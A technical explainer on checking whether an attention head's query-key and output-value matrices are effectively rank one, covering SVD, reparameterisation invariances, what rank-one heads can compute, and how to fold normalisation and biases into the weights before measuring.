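# Checking whether an attention head's query-key and output-value matrices are effectively rank one, and what the finding supports

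## The two matrices of an attention head and what rank one means

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network architecture used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. In each layer, components use these vectors as input and add to them. Most components work on each position separately, but attention heads move information from one position to another. Two matrices determine what a head does. One determines which positions the head takes information from, and the other determines what information it moves.

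Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand, sometimes suspect that one of these matrices is nearly rank one. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind of nonzero matrix, fully described by two directions and one number. That is a much shorter description than the full matrix, which has about 590,000 entries in a small model. The check is simple, but researchers can easily run it on the wrong matrix.

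### From queries and keys to two products

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a "residual stream" that every layer reads from and adds to. Here, x_i denotes the residual vector at position i, a column of d numbers (768 in GPT-2 small).

A head has four weight matrices, which stay fixed once training ends. Three of them shrink a residual vector to a much shorter one, of length d_head (64 in GPT-2 small). They produce a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j. To decide how much position i should draw on position j, the head takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides by a constant:

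s_ij = q_iᵀ k_j / √d_head

The softmax function then turns the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to one, A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il). In a model that generates text from left to right, the sum runs only over positions up to i, a restriction called the causal mask. The head uses these weights to average the values, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and the fourth matrix, W_O, expands the average back to length d. The layer adds the result to x_i.

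Now substitute. The dot product q_iᵀ k_j equals (W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j), which is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. On the output side W_O is linear, so it moves inside the sum. Queries, keys and values drop out, and two products remain:

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d_head, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V

| Matrix | Shape | In GPT-2 small | Fixed after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
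| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d | 64 × 768 | yes |
| W_O | d × d_head | 768 × 64 | yes |
| W_QK (the QK matrix) | d × d | 768 × 768 | yes |
| W_OV (the OV matrix) | d × d | 768 × 768 | yes |
| A (the attention pattern) | n × n for a text of n tokens | depends on the text | no |

This way of writing a head comes from Elhage and colleagues, who use it only for analysis. They advise against running a model this way because multiplying out the products wastes an enormous amount of computation. Their derivation also leaves out biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling of the residual vector before it enters each layer), and anyone measuring a real head has to deal with both first.

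*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) describes the QK matrix as capturing where information comes from and the OV matrix as capturing what moves. Mathematically, the QK matrix takes two residual vectors and returns a score, while the OV matrix takes one residual vector and returns another.

Transpose conventions differ between sources. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, stores all four factors as d × d_head matrices, so the same QK matrix appears as W_Q W_Kᵀ. TransformerLens, a widely used software library, stores residual vectors as rows and puts the weights on the right. Wang's loading code converts once and then compares its products with the library's own to catch a silently transposed matrix. A rank check would miss this error, because transposing a matrix leaves its singular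 values unchanged, and the researcher would then mistake the query side of the head for the key side.

### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. In a rank-one matrix every column is a multiple of a single vector u, and the whole matrix equals u vᵀ for some second vector v, up to a strength. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of such pieces, σ u vᵀ, where the u's have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the v's likewise, and the strengths σ, the singular values, come in falling order. A 2 × 2 case shows all of it:

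```
| 3  0 |     | 1.5  1.5 |     |  1.5  -1.5 |
| 4  5 |  =  | 4.5  4.5 |  +  | -0.5   0.5 |
```

The matrix on the left has rank two, since its columns (3, 4) and (0, 5) point in different directions. Each matrix on the right has rank one. The first is σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ, with σ₁ = 3√5 ≈ 6.7, u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and v₁ = (1, 1)/√2. The second is σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ, with σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.2, u₂ = (3, −1)/√10 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Given an input x, the first matrix computes the number v₁·x, multiplies it by σ₁ and outputs u₁ scaled by the result. The part of x perpendicular to v₁ doesn't affect this output.

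The SVD is the natural tool here because no rank-one matrix is closer to the original than the SVD's first piece, as measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Trained weight matrices are hardly ever exactly rank one, so "effectively rank one" means only that the first piece accounts for the matrix's behaviour to a stated tolerance, by a stated measure.

The decomposition does not fix the individual signs of u₁ and v₁. Replacing them with −u₁ and −v₁ gives the same rank-one matrix, and software returns one of the two versions more or less arbitrarily. The sign of v in "this head reads direction v" is therefore meaningful only relative to the sign of u. For an OV matrix, the pair (u, v) means that an attended vector with a positive component along v adds a positive amount of u, and one with a negative component subtracts it. The pair (−u, −v) describes the same effect, but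 flipping only one vector incorrectly reverses it.

A worse ambiguity appears when two singular values are equal. The identity matrix, for example, stretches every direction by the same amount, so any two perpendicular directions can be its v's, and it has no leading direction to interpret. The problem is milder when the values are nearly equal, but a small change in the weights can still change the leading direction greatly.

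### Low rank comes with the architecture

In GPT-2 small, a head's QK matrix, W_QK, is 768 by 768, but it is built from two matrices that project queries and keys to 64 dimensions. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so W_QK has rank at most 64. The same limit applies to W_OV, because values are also projected to 64 dimensions. At least 704 of each matrix's 768 singular values are therefore zero, regardless of training.

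The cap on rank is a design choice with known drawbacks. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) points out that any d × d matrix could in principle define the scores, and that the transformer's designers chose a low-rank one because it takes less compute. Such a head cannot represent even the plain similarity score xᵀx′ over the whole residual stream, because that requires the identity matrix, which has full rank. In the paper's experiments on in-context regression, where a model must infer a numerical relation from examples in its input, transformers failed unless d_head was nearly as large as the input dimension.

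Calling a head's 768 × 768 OV matrix "low rank" only restates that d_head is 64. A plot of all 768 singular values drops sharply after the 64th because of the matrix shapes alone, though rounding error usually leaves tiny nonzero values beyond it, which can make the drop look like an empirical finding. Anything the head has learned shows up among the first 64 values. Wang reports that in trained weights all d_head singular values are generally nonzero, though effective ranks are often far smaller. A rank-one claim should therefore compare the effective rank with the maximum of 64, not with 768.

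### Why the factors cannot stand in for the product

It would be cheaper to look at W_Q or W_K alone, since each is a small matrix that the model already stores. The trouble is that the head does not determine them. Take any invertible d_head × d_head matrix M, replace W_Q by M W_Q, and replace W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K. The new product is

(M W_Q)ᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ Mᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

because Mᵀ and (M⁻¹)ᵀ cancel. Every score on every text stays the same. On the output side, W_V can become M W_V if W_O becomes W_O M⁻¹. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states both freedoms side by side, and *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that the first survives when the queries and keys have biases, provided the biases transform along with the weights. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) draws the consequence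 for the output side: from what a head outputs, one can identify only the composition of its value and output weights.

A two-dimensional head shows how badly the factors can mislead. Let

W_Q = diag(10, 1) and W_K = diag(1, 10)

W_Q and W_K each have singular values 10 and 1. The leading direction accounts for 100/101, or about 99 per cent, of the sum of squared singular values, so anyone who looked at either matrix alone would call it rank one for practical purposes. But W_Qᵀ W_K = diag(10, 10), which has equal singular values and is therefore as far from rank one as a 2 × 2 matrix can get. The imbalances cancel because the strong direction of the queries lines up with the weak direction of the keys, and vice versa.

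Applying the freedom with M = diag(1/√10, √10) turns both factors into √10 times the identity, which is perfectly even, while the head computes exactly what it did before. The same head's factors can therefore look nearly rank one or far from it, depending on a choice that has no effect on the model. The factors can also look further from rank one than their product is. If both factors are diag(3, 1), the leading direction holds 90 per cent of each factor's sum of squared singular values, but the product is diag(9, 1), where it holds nearly 99 per cent.

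Wang gives a second reason for preferring the product. A head may have a strong key direction that its queries never match. That direction contributes nothing to any score, and its singular value in W_QK is close to zero, but a measurement on W_K alone would count it in full.

Individual coordinates of a query or value vector also depend on the choice of basis, so "dimension 17 of this head" doesn't identify anything in the head's behaviour. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) proves for low-rank products in general that deleting one inner coordinate can change the product by as little as the product's smallest nonzero singular value or by an arbitrarily large amount, depending only on the basis in which the factors are written.

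It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Kim audited eight public checkpoints and found that the paired projections had only mildly unequal norms, with scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077 needed to balance them. But those factors describe only overall size. Multiplying all of W_Q by one number doesn't change the proportions among its singular values. Rank measurements are distorted by imbalance that varies from one direction to the next, which the scale factors do not capture. Measuring the product removes the problem entirely, so there is little reason to rely on the distortion being small.

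Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score at distance Δ uses W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K, where R(Δ) is a rotation. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) works out how W_Q and W_K can still change without changing this product at any Δ. The inner dimensions form d_head/2 planes, and within each plane one can rotate both factors and scale one up while scaling the other down. This is much more restrictive than a free choice of M, but the scales can differ between planes, so the spectrum of W_Q alone is still not a property of the head. The OV matrix is unaffected because rotary encoding doesn't rotate the values.

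### Two other ranks with similar names

Papers on transformers also use "rank" to describe at least two other things, and results about those do not carry over to the head's matrices.

One is the rank of the attention pattern A on a particular text. If the residual vectors of an n-token text are the columns of a matrix X, the scores before softmax form the n × n matrix Xᵀ W_QK X / √d_head, whose rank cannot exceed that of W_QK. The rank of the score matrix can be much lower if the text's residual vectors span few dimensions, so a low-rank score matrix on one text is weak evidence that W_QK is low rank.

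Softmax then breaks the connection in the other direction. It exponentiates each entry separately, and that operation does not respect rank. *RankFormer* (2026), a paper on time-series models, gives the cleanest demonstration: give each token a distinct number u_i, let the scores be the rank-one matrix with entries u_i u_j times a constant, and the attention pattern has full rank. With three tokens and u = (0, 1, 2), the exponentiated scores are

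```
| 1   1     1   |     | 1   1     1    |
| 1   e     e²  |  ≈  | 1   2.7   7.4  |
| 1   e²    e⁴  |     | 1   7.4   54.6 |
```

with determinant about 51, hence rank three. Dividing each row by its sum does not alter that. So a head with an exactly rank-one QK matrix can produce a full-rank attention pattern without any contradiction.

In a left-to-right language model, A always has full rank, so its exact rank carries no information. The causal mask makes A lower triangular, and softmax makes every diagonal entry positive. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so A's determinant is positive and A is invertible. *Kronecker Mask and Interpretive Prompts are Language-Action Video Learners* (2025) uses this argument for a masked video model, and the argument applies to any head with a causal mask, on any text.

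Approximate rank is more informative but easier to misread. Many heads put nearly all their attention on a single position, called an attention sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that when every position attends to the same sink, the head's outputs on that input are close to multiples of one vector, so they form a matrix of approximately rank one. We can't infer the rank of W_OV from this. In one of the paper's experiments, a two-layer transformer had to pick out one token and add a rotated copy of its vector to every position. The layer that did this produced updates of effective rank about one on a given input. But it had to carry every component of the chosen vector to solve the task for random tokens, so its map from source to output could not have been rank one. The shared vector changed from input to input, whereas a rank-one W_OV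 would put every output on every text along the same line.

The other similarly named idea is rank collapse, which concerns the residual vectors themselves. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) proved that in networks built only from attention layers, the token representations converge with depth to a rank-one matrix in which all tokens are identical. Convergence is measured by the distance of the representations from their average. In the restatement by *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), the bound on that distance after l layers contains a factor raised to the power 3^l, which is why the original paper's subtitle includes the phrase "doubly exponentially".

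The theorem assumes no skip connections (the additions that make a residual stream) and no feed-forward layers between the attention layers. According to the same restatement, Wu and colleagues later showed that sparse or local masks slow the collapse, and that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from one to full. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) says that rank collapse only really occurs in linear systems.

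Even when collapse does occur, it develops in the activations over many layers, and heads with full-rank matrices can cause it by repeatedly averaging tokens together. A rank-one head doesn't push an ordinary transformer towards collapse, because it adds a multiple of one fixed vector at each position and the residual stream preserves everything else.

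## What a rank-one matrix lets you say about a head

If a head's QK matrix has exactly one nonzero singular value, then W_QK = σ u vᵀ and the attention score splits into a product of two numbers, one from each position:

s_ij = x_iᵀ (σ u vᵀ) x_j / √d_head = σ (u·x_i)(v·x_j) / √d_head

Position j has a key score b_j = v·x_j, and position i has a query gain g_i = u·x_i. A key's score is the same whichever position attends to it, and the attending position only multiplies every key score by its gain. With a positive gain, the head ranks the keys from highest score to lowest, and a larger gain concentrates the attention without changing the order. A gain of zero spreads attention evenly, and a negative gain reverses the ranking. By contrast, a full-rank head in GPT-2 small has a 64-dimensional query, which can reorder the keys in many ways.

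This has a consequence that a researcher can check in a running model. From the softmax formula,

log(A_ij / A_il) = σ g_i (b_j − b_l) / √d_head

The gain cancels when we divide one log-ratio of attention weights by another at the same query. If the log-ratio for keys 1 and 3 is one and a half times the log-ratio for keys 1 and 2 at one query, the same is true at every query with a nonzero gain. Biases and position-dependent terms can make this ratio vary, but without them, a head whose ratio varies across queries does not have a rank-one QK matrix.

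The OV matrix needs its own symbols, so let W_OV = σ′ u′ v′ᵀ. An attended vector x_j then contributes σ′(v′·x_j) u′. Writing c_j = v′·x_j for the value read at position j,

output at i = σ′ m_i u′, where m_i = Σ_j A_ij c_j

On every text and at every position, the head adds some multiple of the same vector u′. The multiple depends on m_i, a weighted average of the readings c_j, so m_i lies between the smallest and the largest c_j. Because m_i is an average, the head can't count tokens, and five tokens that each have a reading of 1 and share all the attention produce the same output as one such token that takes it all.

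### When both matrices are rank one

Either matrix can be rank one without the other. If only W_QK is, the head ranks the keys in one way but can still move up to 64 numbers from wherever it looks. If only W_OV is, the head can look anywhere but moves one number. When both are rank one, the whole head fits in a single formula. With t_i = σ g_i / √d_head,

output at i = σ′ u′ · Σ_j c_j exp(t_i b_j) / Σ_l exp(t_i b_l)

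The head uses only three numbers from a token's residual vector. It uses b and c when another position attends to the token, and g when the token itself is attending.

Take three keys with key scores (2, 0, −1) and values read (1, 0, −2), and set σ, σ′ and √d_head to 1. For a query with gain 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, so the output along u′ is (7.39 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0.37 × (−2)) / 8.76 ≈ 0.76. Two other queries, with gains 3 and −1, give the remaining rows:

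| Query gain | Attention to key 1 | Attention to key 2 | Attention to key 3 | Output along u′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.705 | −1.38 |

Tripling the gain moves nearly all the attention to key 1, and the output approaches 1, that key's reading. Reversing the gain sends most of the attention to key 3, and the output changes sign. Each of the head's matrices has only one nonzero singular value, but someone who saw only these attention patterns might conclude that the head has two jobs, one for each kind of query.

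The derivative of the average with respect to the gain t is the covariance of the key scores b and the readings c under the current attention weights. In the example, keys with higher scores also have higher readings, so the output rises with the gain throughout. If v and v′ are the same direction, the output always rises with the gain, from the smallest reading when t is very negative to the largest when t is very positive. This arrangement suits a head that has to find the largest number in a list.

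### Only two keys can win

Key 2 never receives the most attention, either at the gains in the table or at any other gain. Its share peaks at about 35 per cent, at a gain of −0.23, where key 3 receives 44 per cent.

For a fixed set of keys, the key that maximises t_i b_j receives the most attention from query i. This is the key with the highest score b_j if t_i is positive and the one with the lowest if t_i is negative. If t_i is zero, all the keys tie. A key with a score strictly between the extremes can therefore never receive more attention than every other key, for any query. It also always receives less than half of the attention, because one of the two extreme keys receives at least as much as it does and the other receives some.

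A similar restriction holds in higher dimensions. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) studies output layers, where a model picks the word whose weight vector has the largest dot product with the model's final vector. It builds on an earlier result that a word can never come first if its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that encloses them. In one dimension the hull is an interval, and only the options at its two ends can come first. In two dimensions it can be a triangle, and a fourth option inside it can never come first. The restriction loosens quickly as dimensions are added. With four options, one dimension allows 2 of the 24 possible orders, two dimensions allow 12, and three allow all 24.

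A rank-one QK matrix can't match each token to its own partner, because that requires a different highest-scoring token for each one. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, makes the same point in terms of matrices. If you replace the largest entry in each row of a rank-one matrix with 1 and every other entry with 0, the result has rank at most two, as long as no row is entirely zero, which would make all its entries tie. Wong also shows that rank two is enough for every row to have its largest entry in a different column. If you place n tokens at different points on a circle and score them by dot product, each token's best match is itself.

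Wong calls this construction somewhat artificial because it assumes unlimited precision. For 50,000 tokens spaced evenly around a circle, a token's score with itself exceeds its score with a neighbour by only about 8 × 10⁻⁹. Softmax could separate the two clearly only if the scores were more than a hundred million times larger. A head that matches tokens reliably therefore needs more dimensions than this construction uses, though perhaps not very many. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) reports that Likhosherstov and colleagues showed that a rank of about log N is enough for any sparse attention pattern over N tokens.

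The two-winner argument assumes that the score is the product of the query's gain t and the key score b_j, but a bias in the query projection adds a term a_j that depends only on the key. In the example, adding (0, 1, 0) to the scores would make key 2 the winner at zero gain. If a_j = −b_j²/2, then t b_j + a_j is largest for the key whose b_j is closest to t, so the query can select any key by setting t to that key's b_j. For a head with query biases, the restriction therefore applies only if the rank-one matrix also accounts for the biases.

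### What the causal mask changes

The proof assumes a fixed set of available keys. In a left-to-right language model, each new position adds a key, which can change the two candidates for the highest attention score.

An attention pattern that peaks along the diagonal is not evidence against a rank-one QK matrix, even though it may look like each token is being matched with itself. If key scores rise steadily with position, each token has the highest score so far, and with positive gains every position attends most to itself. A rank-one QK matrix can therefore produce n different most-attended tokens in a text of n tokens. With negative gains, every position attends most to the first token instead.

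Attending to the previous token is much harder. At position i, key i−1 has to get more attention than key i and all the earlier keys, so its score must be either the highest or the lowest among the first i keys. If it is the highest, then at the next position key i must have the lowest score, since it scored below key i−1. By the same reasoning, key i+1 must then have the highest. The key scores therefore have to alternate between new highs and new lows, as in −1, 2, −3, 4, −5, and the query gains have to change sign at every position.

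A rank-one head with exactly these scores would attend to the previous token. But the closest competitor is always the key two places further back, so keeping the previous token's score 5 units higher would require scores of about 2,500 by position 1,000. A trained head could work this way, but it would be surprising to find one.

### Top outputs and the sign of the eigenvalue

The unembedding matrix W_U turns the final residual vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Along the direct path to the output, a head with a rank-one OV matrix adds σ′ m_i W_U u′ to the logits, where W_U u′ is a fixed list with one number per token and σ′ m_i is a single multiplier. When the multiplier is positive, the head raises the token with the largest entry most, and when it is negative, the token with the smallest entry. At most two tokens can therefore be the top output of a rank-one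 OV matrix. Such a matrix can't copy every token in the vocabulary, because that requires each token to be the top output when the head attends to it.

This severe limit on which words can be the top prediction is specific to very low rank. Grivas and colleagues searched 7 language models and 143 translation models, whose output layers take inputs with hundreds of dimensions, for words that could never be the top prediction. They found such words in 13 of the translation models, and most were rare and noisy vocabulary items.

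The restriction applies only to the head's own contribution to the logits. The sum of the other components' contributions acts like the bias terms discussed above, so a small contribution along u′ can decide which of two nearly tied tokens gets the higher logit, even if both are far from the ends of the head's list. Grivas and colleagues note that with a bias, the size of the input also matters, because some words have the highest logit only within a bounded region.

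If a rank-one head can't copy tokens, it may still pass on the one property it reads. Its eigenvalue tells us whether it does. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor. Dropping the primes, W_OV u = σ u (v·u), so the write direction u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue

λ = σ (u·v)

The matrix sends every vector perpendicular to v to zero, so it has no other nonzero eigenvalue. If the attended tokens have an average reading m along v, the head writes σ m u at the attending position, which changes that position's own reading along v by λm. A positive λ moves the attending position towards the property the head read, and a negative λ moves it away. If λ is zero, the head writes in a direction it does not read, as it would if it translated one kind of information into another.

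The sign of λ, unlike the sign of v alone, does not depend on the software, because flipping both u and v leaves u·v unchanged. But the sign is informative only if λ is large enough relative to σ. The ratio λ/σ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.04, so a ratio of −0.03 is no evidence of suppression.

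When the matrix is only roughly rank one, the leading piece's eigenvalue describes the full head only to the extent that the remainder is small. In the 2 × 2 example from the previous section, the two rank-one pieces have nonzero eigenvalues 6 and 2, while the full matrix has eigenvalues 3 and 5, so only the sums agree.

### One job can need many directions

According to *B01 — SVD / Spectral Analysis*, a methods page on measuring circuits in models, a head that performs a single interpretable operation, such as copying the previous token, should have a spectrum dominated by one or two singular values, while a flatter spectrum points to several superposed operations.

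Copying the previous token is a poor example of what a rank-one head does. The head has to attend one position back and reproduce the token it finds there. The natural OV matrix for reproducing tokens is the identity on the part of the residual stream that holds token identity, and the identity's singular values are all equal. A head whose OV matrix is dominated by one singular value would have only two top outputs, so it wouldn't be copying tokens in the usual sense.

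The QK matrix, which picks out the previous token, can also have equal singular values. Suppose a model represents position by sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Each frequency places the position on a circle, and moving back one token rotates each circle by its own fixed angle. A QK matrix that performs these rotations with equal weight has equal singular values. A single frequency would need only two singular values, but it would have the same precision problem as the tokens on a circle. So "copy the previous token" is easy to name, yet both of its matrices can have a flat spectrum.

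Amsel and colleagues trained small transformers to take a set of points on a sphere and output, for each point, the one farthest from it. In one-layer models with full-rank heads, the learned QK matrix was nearly a multiple of −I, with a factor above 1,000. Points that are far apart have a low dot product, so a large negative multiple of the identity selects the farthest one. This is clearly a single job, yet the matrix's spectrum is almost exactly flat across all 64 dimensions.

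A head's rank reflects how many independent numbers its job requires, not how many jobs it does. A rank-one head can attend to names and record that a name occurred, because each step needs only one number. Attending to tokens that match the current one takes more, since the head needs enough numbers to tell the possible matches apart. The methods page warns that a spectrum shows what a circuit could compute, and that only causal tests show whether the model needs it. But using the page's rule to screen for interpretable heads would tend to discard copying and matching heads, which are among the easiest to understand.

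### What low rank costs

The two-winner argument does not apply when there are only two keys, since both can win. Amsel and colleagues show that low rank is a disadvantage even then. They study the nearest-neighbour function, which takes several points on the unit sphere in d dimensions and one further point y, and outputs the point closest to y. A single full-rank head does this for any number of points. Because ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2x·y for unit vectors, the closest point has the largest dot product with y, so W_QK can be a large multiple of the identity and W_OV can be the identity.

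The paper proves lower bounds for low-rank heads using just two points at right angles. A layer whose heads have rank r needs roughly at least (d/r)^(1/ε) heads to bring the squared error down to ε, and when ε is very small the number becomes exponential in d. Choosing between x₁ and x₂ means finding the sign of (x₁ − x₂)·y, which depends equally on every direction. A low-rank head uses only a few directions, so it captures a small part of the function, and many heads are needed to approximate the whole.

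The proof allows the low-rank heads to compute attention weights by any function of y and a rank-r projection of the points, and it doesn't restrict their OV matrices. Adding biases or the common position encodings therefore doesn't get around the result. In a variant that handicaps one of the points by a fixed amount and uses much longer input vectors, even heads with 99 per cent of full rank fail in high enough dimension, unless their number or the size of their weights is exponential in d − r.

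Adding a second layer can partly compensate for low rank. A random rank-one head picks the correct one of two points with probability above one half by an amount of order 1/√d. Amsel and colleagues prove that a second layer can take a majority vote over about d³/ε² such heads, provided each point carries a label in extra dimensions so that the votes can be counted. They conjecture that no low-rank transformer of fixed size can pick the correct point regardless of how many points there are.

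Their experiments used standard transformers with 64 dimensions and 16 points. With one layer, only full-rank heads learned the farthest-point task accurately. Even 128 heads of rank 32 did not, despite having many times more parameters than one full-rank head. Adding layers narrowed the gap but did not close it. The version published at ICLR 2025, *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, stresses that standard software sets the rank by dividing the model's width among the heads, so adding heads lowers the rank of each and can severely reduce accuracy on some tasks. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) likewise reports that adding heads eventually hurt performance when each head shrank to make room, but steadily improved it when head size stayed fixed.

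Selecting an arbitrary set of keys also takes many dimensions. *First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026) considers a text with r copies of one key token, where the tokens after each copy determine whether it still matters at the end. The head must rank every copy that matters above every copy that doesn't, for all 2^(r−1) combinations. If a key reflects only its own token and position, as in a model's first layer, this requires d_head ≥ r − 2, even with any fixed positional bias. A one-dimensional head can therefore handle at most three copies. In one-layer experiments with d_head = 4, ordinary softmax attention failed on all 15 random seeds with 10, 14 and 18 copies, but succeeded on every seed once d_head was r + 2.

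A model with rank-one heads can still be useful. Liu points out that such theorems constrain the attention weights of one head, not what a whole layer can compute. Liu also cites a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that one attention layer with low-rank weights, combined with feed-forward layers, can approximate any continuous function that treats its inputs symmetrically. Having too few heads can also limit a layer. Tesfaye et al. (2026), in *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One*, found that training reliably produced two-head solutions for graphs with cycles, while one-head models struggled.

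Evidence from language models on how much rank a head needs is less direct. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) tests a design in which all heads share one full key and value projection and each head adds a low-rank correction. Heads stayed specialised only if the correction's rank was at least about 0.36 to 0.43 times d_head, or 23 to 28 for a d_head of 64. This is far above one, but it describes the whole set of heads, and individual heads may need far less.

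### OV rank and stored facts

In nearest-neighbour search, the burden falls on the QK matrix. Wong studies a task where it falls mostly on the OV matrix: memorising facts. The models are single attention layers without feed-forward layers, trained to complete triples such as "Astrid born_in Singapore" from the first two tokens. Wong treats a database as a three-dimensional array of subjects, predicates and objects, and compares its rank with that of the array of logits the layer produces. The estimate for the layer is

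d_model + n_heads × d_OV

where d_model is the width of the residual stream and d_OV is the inner dimension of the OV matrix. It is a likely lower bound that rests on assumptions about training, not a theorem. The inner dimension of the QK matrix does not appear in it at all.

Wong shows why with a small example in which three people each have a country of birth and a country of residence, each of them either Singapore or Malaysia. The head attends equally to the person and the predicate, which needs only a constant, rank-one QK matrix. Wong stores the six facts in a rank-two OV matrix with one column per country.

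Rank one is enough to get all six answers right here. Suppose the head writes along a single direction, where positive values favour Singapore and negative values favour Malaysia, and reads 0 from Astrid, 4 from Bernard, −4 from Colin, 2 from "born_in" and −2 from "lives_in". Averaging person and predicate gives 1 for Astrid's birthplace (Singapore) and −1 for her residence (Malaysia). Bernard's averages are 3 and 1, so both his answers are Singapore, and Colin's are −1 and −3, so both of his are Malaysia. This works because there are only two possible answers. A third country would need another dimension, or an offset from elsewhere in the model.

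Wong trained 3,947 pairings of small layers and random databases, with inner dimensions from one to six. When the correct object only needed the highest logit, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 could memorise databases with a rank bound of 80. When the correct object needed a probability of at least 0.95, the databases that layers could memorise had a rank only one to two times the layer's estimated rank. At this stricter threshold, moving dimensions from the QK matrix to the OV matrix improved accuracy without changing the number of parameters.

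Raising the QK dimension also improved accuracy somewhat when the OV dimension was small, which Wong's estimate doesn't explain. A head with a rank-one OV matrix falls in that range, so its attention pattern may have a larger effect than the estimate suggests on how many facts the head can help store.

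## Preparing the matrix before measuring its rank

The formulas so far assumed that a head receives unnormalised residual vectors and has no biases. In practice, heads receive normalised vectors, many have biases, and softmax discards part of every score. Any of these can make a head look much closer to rank one than it is, or much further from it. The preparation therefore has five steps, in this order: folding the normalisation into the weights, including the biases, choosing coordinates, removing what softmax discards, and weighting the matrix by the inputs the head typically receives.

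### Folding in the normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's d entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. Yamagiwa and colleagues split it into four steps in order to simplify it. If P = I − 11ᵀ/d subtracts the mean (1 is the all-ones vector), γ holds the gains and β the shifts, then

LN(x) = diag(γ) P x / std(x) + β

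Everything except the division by std(x) is linear or constant, so the next weights and biases can absorb it:

W_Q becomes W_Q diag(γ) P, and b_Q becomes b_Q + W_Q β

The same goes for keys and values. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean or add a shift, so only the gains need folding. In TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module, this means switching off the options for folding biases and centring weights.

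The gains matter because they enter the QK matrix twice, through the queries and through the keys. For example, if a two-dimensional head with RMSNorm has the identity as its raw QK matrix and gains of 3 and 1, the folded matrix is diag(9, 1), and its first direction holds 99 per cent of the energy (the sum of squared singular values). Conversely, gains of 1/3 and 1 fold a raw matrix of diag(9, 1) into the identity.

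The remaining step is the division by std(x), which multiplies each position's vector by one positive number. This doesn't change the rank of anything, but key scores and query gains must be computed from the normalised vectors. Scaling a query only sharpens or flattens its attention, but scaling the keys by different factors can change their order. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one head in GPT-2 small, imitates the effect by scaling all inputs to length √d. Wang adds that the factor varies with the input, so the strength of a path through several layers is uncertain even when each matrix is known exactly. From here on, x_i is the vector after this division.

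If the model uses layer normalisation, the OV matrix's output should also be centred. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from the input to every later component, so anything a head writes along the all-ones direction is lost. Replacing W_O by P W_O removes that output in advance. Otherwise, a head that writes a large multiple of the all-ones vector could look rank one because of output that no later layer can use. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies this step before SVD on the heads of CLIP, a model of images and text. The step does not apply to RMSNorm models, where later layers can use the all-ones direction.

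### Biases as a constant coordinate

With biases, the score before division by √d_head has four terms:

q_iᵀ k_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j + x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ b_K + b_Qᵀ W_K x_j + b_Qᵀ b_K

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, put all four into one matrix by adding a coordinate to every input that always equals 1:

```
              | b_Qᵀ b_K   b_Qᵀ W_K |
augmented  =  |                     |
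              | W_Qᵀ b_K   W_Qᵀ W_K |
```

TransformerLens uses the same method when it refactors heads that have biases. The augmented matrix has d + 1 rows and columns, but its rank still cannot exceed d_head.

The two terms that contain b_K are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. In a head without rotary encoding, the key bias therefore has no effect, and setting it to zero before the SVD is safest because a large key bias could otherwise supply the leading term. The term b_Qᵀ W_K x_j does matter, because it is the key-only term that can break the limit of two winning keys.

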